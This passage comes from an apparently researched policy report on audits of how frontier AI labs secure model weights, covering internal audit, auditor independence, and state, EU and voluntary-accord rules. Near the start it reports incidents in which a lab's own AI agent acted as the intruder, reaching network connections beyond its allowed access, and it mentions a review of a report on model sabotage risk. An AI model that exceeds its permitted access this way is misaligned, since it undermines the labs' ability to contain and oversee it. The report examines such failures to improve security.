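| An unauthorised group reportedly reached Claude Mythos Preview through a contractor's access | Control over a supplier's access | A register of everyone with access, including contractors | Compare the register with the accounts in use, and try a contractor's login |

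Controls for all three problems exist, but no single list included them all. RAND's seven measures could have led an auditor to check the contractor, but none covers what an AI agent may contact. Cyber Essentials requires firewalls and secure configuration, but its assessors concentrate on office devices and internet-facing services. The agencies' ten incident practices best match the first two incidents, but they were published after those incidents.

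Both labs advertise SOC 2 reports and ISO 27001 certificates to business customers, but these provide little information about an evaluation environment unless the audits covered it.

None of these incidents was a theft of weights. In the first two, the intruder was the lab's own model, and in the third, outsiders reportedly gained use of a model rather than a copy of it. They are still relevant to theft, because a network connection that lets an agent out might also let a file out, and a contractor's login that gives access to an unreleased model might be a first step towards stealing its weights.

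No frontier lab has publicly confirmed that an intruder stole its weights. The leaks at Meta and Mistral that RAND counted involved people who already had legitimate access to the files. This record is weak evidence that labs are secure. If six labs each had a 15 per cent chance of a theft every year, there would still be about a 5 per cent chance of no thefts at any of them in three years (0.85¹⁸). The record also leaves out any theft that a lab didn't notice or chose not to disclose.

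### From criminals to states

Some evidence suggests that basic controls also hinder capable attackers. Cyber Essentials began when a forerunner of the NCSC investigated attacks on several large organisations. Anne W writes that capable actors carried out all of these attacks without cutting-edge techniques, and that one or more of five controls would have stopped each attack from progressing. The Bank of England's simulated attacks on financial firms, some of which imitated state attackers, also succeeded largely through ordinary weaknesses.

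Those investigators showed that the attackers' techniques would have failed, but not that the attackers would then have given up. A capable agency uses simple methods when they work, because advanced ones cost more and lose their value once a victim discovers them. If a lab blocks the simple methods, the agency can switch to advanced ones.

Criminals, on the other hand, often give up. A gang that wants money can move on to a firm with weaker defences, so part of the benefit in the insurance figures may come from being a less convenient victim than other firms. A state that wants one particular lab's model can't switch to another lab in the same way.

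An agency can also keep trying. If a lab's controls stop a hypothetical 92 per cent of attempts, a gang that tries once has an 8 per cent chance of success. An agency that makes ten independent attempts has a 57 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, and twenty attempts raise the chance to 81 per cent. Real attempts are not fully independent, because defenders learn from the ones they detect, although a lab that detects few attempts learns little from them.

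A bad result on basic controls is much more informative than a good one, because a lab that fails them is probably open to criminals and states alike. Passing probably means that a lab has become harder for criminals to rob, though how much harder is uncertain. The studies of claims and known flaws give a board almost no basis for estimating a passing lab's odds against a determined state.

Labs could produce better evidence themselves. Before each simulated attack, the auditor would record which controls had passed the audit and which routes to the weights those controls should block. Comparing this record with the testers' results would show whether they had got through any controls that had passed or only through those that had failed. A few dozen such comparisons, across many systems and several labs, would start to show which audit results predict resistance to attack. For state attacks,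 the comparison would again depend on government testers.

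## Who performs the audit and who can enforce it

An audit result is informative only if the auditor was able to find problems and free to report them. A lab's own staff know its systems best, but the lab pays their salaries. An outside firm is more independent, though the lab usually chooses it and pays its fees. Government inspectors don't depend on the lab's money, but few of them are likely to understand a training cluster.

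### Auditors inside the company

An internal audit team checks whether its own company's controls work and reports directly to the board. The practice dates from the 1930s and is now standard at listed companies, financial firms and public bodies. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick et al., 2025) describes how a lab could organise such a team.

Internal audit differs from a security team in that it reports directly to the board. Suppose the head of research wants to skip two-person approval of weight exports for a month, and the head of security objects. If both report to the same executive, that executive can settle the matter, and the board may never hear of it. An internal auditor who found the exception could tell the board.

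The head of internal audit proposes a yearly plan, based on the company's biggest risks, and the board approves it. Gomez and colleagues divide what the plan could cover into three levels:

- Model-level audits check a model's dangerous capabilities and whether its safeguards work. They do nothing to stop anyone copying the weights.
- System-level audits cover the protection of weights, access controls, logging and incident response.
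- Governance-level audits check who makes decisions, what the board hears and whether the company follows its own policies.

Audits of protection against theft take place mostly at the system level, where ordinary IT auditors can use much of what they already know, so a lab could start hiring them now. Governance audits are cheaper but can give false comfort if nobody checks the systems too. The credit agency Equifax had risk registers and incident policies before its 2017 breach, yet it left known vulnerabilities unpatched, and attackers exploited them.

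A lab can employ its internal auditors, hire them from outside, or do some of each:

| Arrangement | Main advantage | Main drawback | Risk to the lab's secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-house | Auditors know the systems and can follow repairs over time | Outsiders may think the lab is marking its own homework | Low |
| Co-sourced: an internal head of audit brings in specialists | Combines inside knowledge with outside expertise | Responsibility for a finding can become unclear | Medium |
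| Outsourced | Quick to set up, with an established method | The firm knows less about the lab and may also sell it advice | High |

Gomez and colleagues favour an internal head of audit who can call on outside specialists. That suits model weights, since the lab could restrict the most sensitive evidence to a few employees. But the specialists may then have to take too much on trust. When METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, it relied mainly on the company's answers to detailed questions about its assumptions. In an audit of weight security, somebody has to check answers such as "there are no copies outside these two clusters".

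In-house audit teams may lack independence because the people who understand a lab's security well enough to audit it may have helped build it. A waiting period before they audit their former team would help, though a small lab might struggle to spare anyone for long.

Most companies audit high-risk areas about once a year. Labs release major models roughly every 110 days, so a yearly cycle would span about three releases. Full quarterly audits are rare even in high-risk industries because each one takes weeks of work from the auditors and the people they question. Gomez and colleagues also describe rapid reviews, which give limited assurance within six to eight weeks, and continuous auditing, in which software constantly checks controls.

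Continuous checks work well for permissions and network settings. A lab should finish reviewing a new cluster before putting any weights there, because even a rapid review may take longer than a thief needs to copy them.

### Whether labs have internal auditors and independent boards

In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that labs had assurance over their whole organisation or their compliance with their own safety policies. Labs did have certificates such as ISO 27001 and outside testing of particular models. A lab could also have internal auditors without publicising them. Meta, Nvidia and Google's parent company are listed companies, so they probably have internal auditors, but that doesn't show that anyone audits how they protect model weights.

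The White House Accord commits its signatories to having an internal team that checks their controls, a role close to internal audit. But the same team must also make sure that problems get fixed. If it manages the repairs itself, it will later be judging its own work. The engineers responsible for a control should repair it, and the team should only confirm that the repair works.

The Accord also requires an "independent" board committee without defining the word. Directors usually count as independent if they are not employees and have no significant business with the company. Some labs had similar arrangements before the Accord. In 2024, OpenAI turned its safety and security committee into a board committee independent of management, and Anthropic's oversight trust can appoint directors. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes, so even directors with no other tie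 to him depend on him to keep their seats.

A committee also needs information that management hasn't selected. From 1 January 2027, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* will require large developers to let employees who deal with serious safety incidents report dangers or violations anonymously inside the company. Officers and directors must see these reports at least once a quarter, except any that accuse them personally. An engineer could then report a violation of the Act to the board even if her manager wanted her to keep quiet.

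### Who is fit to audit a lab

The same Act (SB 315) makes Illinois the first American state to require outside audits of frontier developers, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). From 1 January 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year. The rules for these auditors are a useful test case because they are far more detailed than anything in the Accord.

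**Competence.** The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience of employing or contracting experts in the safety of frontier models. The Act does not mention experts in computer security. A firm experienced in testing whether models give dangerous answers might therefore qualify more easily than one that specialises in breaking into networks, although the second would be better at checking whether a thief could reach the weights. A lab should hire a team with expertise in both model safety and computer security.

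Neither the lab nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. But the lab still chooses the auditor and can replace a strict one the following year. The Act doesn't define "financial interest". Shares would clearly count, but a large consulting contract might not. The auditor must disclose conflicts in its report, so readers might at least learn of such a contract.

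Semafor's *New group aims to professionalize AI auditing* (2023) reports that the International Association of Algorithmic Auditors, a professional body founded that year, wanted auditors to answer only to the public or a regulator and to have no financial ties to the companies they examine. Taken literally, that would rule out fees from labs, so someone else would have to pay. A more modest reform would have the independent committee of a lab's board appoint the auditor for several years and publicly explain any decision to end the contract early. Management would then have less power to punish the auditor for an unfavorable report.

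Under the Act, the auditor gets all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of what the lab publishes. The wording is broad but refers to materials, so a lab could argue that it doesn't have to let the auditor interview administrators or attack a live system. An auditor of weight security should settle this in the contract.

**Secrecy.** The lab may require the auditor to work on its premises, and may restrict note-taking, copying and the removal of documents. These limits help keep the lab's defences secret, but they also make it harder to check the auditor's work. Auditors normally keep records of their evidence so that a reviewer can see how they reached their opinion. If the lab keeps all the records, it might lose or alter them before the review. The auditor could instead seal them in a room at the lab that neither side can enter alone.

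### Whether the Accord should set rules for auditors

Schellman is an assessment firm that sells AI audits. Its chief executive, Avani Desai (2026), argues in *Schellman CEO* that the Accord doesn't define who may conduct audits or what independence means, so two companies could both keep their promise under it with audits of very different quality. She gives the example of a firm that helps design a lab's controls, agrees to a narrow scope and then issues a favourable report. Customers may take the report as an endorsement of the whole system.

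Desai wants auditors to meet minimum qualifications, disclose commercial relationships before work begins, publish their methods and have their work independently reviewed. She says reports should state what the auditor left out. She also warns that if audits become too expensive, smaller developers won't be able to take part.

Another auditor makes a similar case in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), arguing that a credible audit market protects both the public and careful auditors who might otherwise be undercut. The auditor is fairly open about the commercial interest. Rules on qualifications and accreditation would favour firms that already have them, and Schellman describes its own services as accredited. Such rules could also exclude a small group of excellent hackers who have never issued a formal audit report.

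The argument can still be right, because a lab that cares mainly about price and a quick pass has reason to choose a weak auditor, and outsiders may be unable to tell. Disclosure and quality review address that problem directly. Accreditation needs more care, and a lead auditor could meet the requirement while hiring unaccredited specialists to carry out the test attacks.

There is also a case for letting the companies set the terms. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that labs have technical knowledge that regulators may lack, and that rules prescribing every technical safeguard could soon be obsolete. A company can also change its auditor's instructions in a week, while changing a government rule may take years.

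Another risk is political. Eastland (2026), in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, reports that Trump administration officials distrusted some of the groups best suited to evaluate frontier models because of their perceived ideology. Many safety reviewers have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and whose supporters generally favour slower AI development. If the administration wrote the rules on who may audit, it could exclude competent evaluators for political reasons, and labs might prefer to choose their own auditors.

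The objection that rules become obsolete applies mainly to technical controls. A limit on network traffic may make no sense on next year's hardware, but a ban on auditors reviewing controls they designed will still make sense in ten years. Companies could agree on common rules for auditors and still choose their own safeguards. If they didn't trust the government to write those rules, a professional body could.

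### What the laws require

Illinois, California and New York have passed laws aimed at the most severe risks from frontier AI. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that the laws share a core template. Under this template, large developers must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how they manage catastrophic risks.

The Illinois law covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Their frameworks must describe how they protect "unreleased model weights" from unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. Nee's *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights* gives 1 January 2027 as the start date for the weight safeguard requirement. The Act takes effect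 on that date, but under its text the framework duty and the audits both begin on 1 January 2028.

The Act doesn't define "unreleased" in the phrase "unreleased model weights". This ambiguity affects audits of labs that offer a model to the public but keep its weights private. The sensible reading is that the duty still applies, because the weights haven't been released, but a lab might argue that the phrase covers only models that customers can't yet use.

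The auditor measures the lab mostly against its own promises. The lab's framework must describe how it takes account of national and international standards and industry best practice, but the Illinois General Assembly didn't name any. If a lab writes that it "restricts access to weights and reviews its practices every year", an auditor can hardly fail it for letting 300 people copy the weights. The auditor would measure a lab against RAND's 262 controls for SL3 if the lab wrote them into its framework.

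A lab could make any of the competing standards enforceable in Illinois by putting it in its framework, whether that standard is a short list, a long catalogue or a yearly simulated theft. But the lab would then take on legal risk that a competitor with a vaguer framework avoids. If it later weakens the framework in any important way, it must publish the change and its reasons within 30 days.

The audit report must state whether the lab has "substantially complied", describe any material deviations and assess the lab's internal controls in detail. The lab then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. It can redact whatever is necessary to protect its security, which may well include most of what the auditor found about the weights.

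Only the state Attorney General can sue for penalties, but the report that the lab must send him can have the same redactions. The Act also allows redactions when he asks for access. He might therefore know that the auditor found a deviation in weight security without knowing whether it was a late review or an unguarded backup. It would make more sense to let a few officials with security training read the full report at the lab.

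A court can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation, such as failing to have an audit or failing to follow the framework, and up to $3 million for each later one. For a company with revenue of $500 million, the first fine would be at most 0.2 per cent of that. Brundage and colleagues estimated that a moderately thorough audit of a lab would cost $1 million or more, so a first fine for skipping an audit might be no higher than the cost of having one. The lab might worry more about the bad publicity than about the fine.

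The law is also weak on reporting thefts. A developer has 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident", but theft of weights counts only if it results in death or injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model and used it quietly, the lab would probably have no duty under this rule to tell Illinois. A report made after somebody had been hurt would be too late to stop the copy from spreading.

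California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also requires large developers to publish a framework covering the security of unreleased weights. New York's RAISE Act follows the same template and takes effect in January 2027. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026) finds no equivalent of the Illinois audit duty in either law. In all three states, only the attorney general can enforce the law, and people harmed by a violation can't sue under it, as MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes.

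In September 2026 California enacted SB 813, which gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set up a system for designating "independent verification organizations" with proven expertise in AI risk. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the agency will convene working groups to identify standards, and the organisations will report to the agency and the legislature each year. CIO Dive reports that a companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity.

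*Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the office of SB 813's sponsor, Sen. Jerry McNerney, describes the bill as a "first-in-the-nation framework" for independent assessments. However, the official summary of the final version lists no requirement that labs hire an independent assessor. An early draft gave labs an incentive to seek certification voluntarily. If someone sued over harm caused by a certified model, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the claimant proved otherwise. Legislators dropped this protection, which could have shielded a lab that had paid a lenient assessor for its certificate.

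The two states' laws could work together. Illinois requires labs to hire auditors, and California is building a way to identify good ones. But California's deadline falls on the day the Illinois duty begins, so labs may have no designated organisations to choose from for their first Illinois audits.

The European Union has gone further in asking labs to say which attackers they mean to stop. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Code asks signatories to set a security goal that specifies these attackers, including criminal groups and insiders. They must then adopt the safeguards it lists, or alternatives that achieve the same objectives. An auditor could use that goal much as they would use a RAND security level.

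Under the Code, signatories make the board or an equivalent body responsible for assurance that the company manages its risks adequately. Gomez and colleagues explain that the company can choose whether employees or outsiders provide that assurance. The European Commission's AI Office supervises compliance with the AI Act, which allows fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

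| Law or code | Does it name a security standard? | Who checks? | What can follow a failure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | No; the lab describes its own practices | An outside auditor each year from 2028; the Attorney General | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation |
| California SB 53 | No; the lab describes its own practices | The Attorney General; no required outside audit | Up to $1 million per violation |
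| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Not yet; working groups will identify standards | Designated or registered auditors, if a lab hires them | No penalty for a lab in the official summary of SB 813 |
| New York RAISE Act | No; the lab describes its own practices | The Attorney General; no required outside audit | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation |
| EU Code of Practice | No single standard, but a list of safeguards and a stated goal | The company's own assurance; the AI Office | Fines under the AI Act |

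### What other regulated industries suggest for the Accord

According to RAND's comparison of American security regimes, the regimes exist because officials and industry bodies in sectors such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care concluded that market forces alone would not produce adequate security. Mitch and colleagues describe how the regimes use rewards and penalties to change what is profitable for a company. An AI lab has the same incentive problem, because it bears the whole cost of better security but only part of the harm if a thief misuses its model.

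American nuclear plants undergo strong verification, with their federal regulator organising mock attacks on them at least once every three years. Enforcement depends heavily on legal authority. When Congress let the authority for the chemical plant security programme lapse in July 2023, federal inspectors could no longer enforce its requirements.

Mitch and colleagues found that companies comply less, and leave more gaps in their security, when any of a regime's four foundational elements is weak. On these four, the Accord does well only on verification:

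| Element | What it involves | What the Accord provides |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership and institutional capacity | A body with the authority, money and expertise to run the regime | No supervising agency |
| Security requirements | Common expectations for protecting systems, data and buildings | None on theft; the companies are to write minimum standards for their internal controls |
| Compliance verification | Audits, inspections and reports | An internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee, but no common method |
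| Enforcement | Penalties, or the loss of a benefit such as a certificate | None |

Crowell & Moring report that the Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump announced on 4 October 2026, will coordinate federal policy and produce a report within 120 days, or by about 1 February 2027. That deadline falls just after the date by which the companies have agreed to have minimum standards. The Force could provide some leadership by recommending that a federal agency review those standards, but coordinating policy is different from inspecting labs.

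State law may also give the Accord a little more force. From January 2027, the Illinois Act will prohibit materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. A large lab that falsely claimed to have had an independent audit of those risks could be fined, even though the Accord is voluntary. The rule would not apply to a lab that said nothing, and it exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith.

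RAND's team rates four ways to govern labs by how much security they would achieve, how likely labs would be to comply and how heavy the burden would be:

| Approach | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards that the government enforces | High | High | High |
| Approval for companies that sell to the government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification by an industry body | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
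| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Low |

These ratings are judgements based on case studies and interviews, and a government programme can do worse than its rating suggests. The Pentagon's CMMC had legal force and government leadership, yet officials suspended its outside assessments because of cost and a shortage of auditors. A similar shortage could easily delay a mandatory scheme for AI labs. Illinois has left about a year and a half to prepare between signing the law and requiring the first audits.

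The Accord is currently somewhere between self-regulation and industry certification. In the certification scheme that Mitch and colleagues sketch, companies join voluntarily but then have to follow the rules. An outside auditor examines each company, a committee reviews the result, and a public register lists those that pass. The industry body can suspend a company that stops complying and announce the suspension. The signatories could add all of this without waiting for Congress, though the antitrust concerns about their meetings would be stronger if they could punish a competitor.

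Customers and insurers could also use a register. A bank could refuse to buy from an uncertified lab, and the lost contract might cost the lab more than a $1 million fine. That depends on customers caring about the theft of weights, which mostly harms other people. The federal government has a clearer interest. RAND's second approach would make security a condition of selling AI to federal agencies, so a lab that failed could lose its authorisation and that business.

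Even if the government preferred self-regulation, it could improve the audits. Mitch and colleagues suggest sharing intelligence about attackers and giving labs more access to government penetration testing and staff vetting. A private auditor can't supply these, and a lab defending its weights against a state would need them under any of the four approaches.
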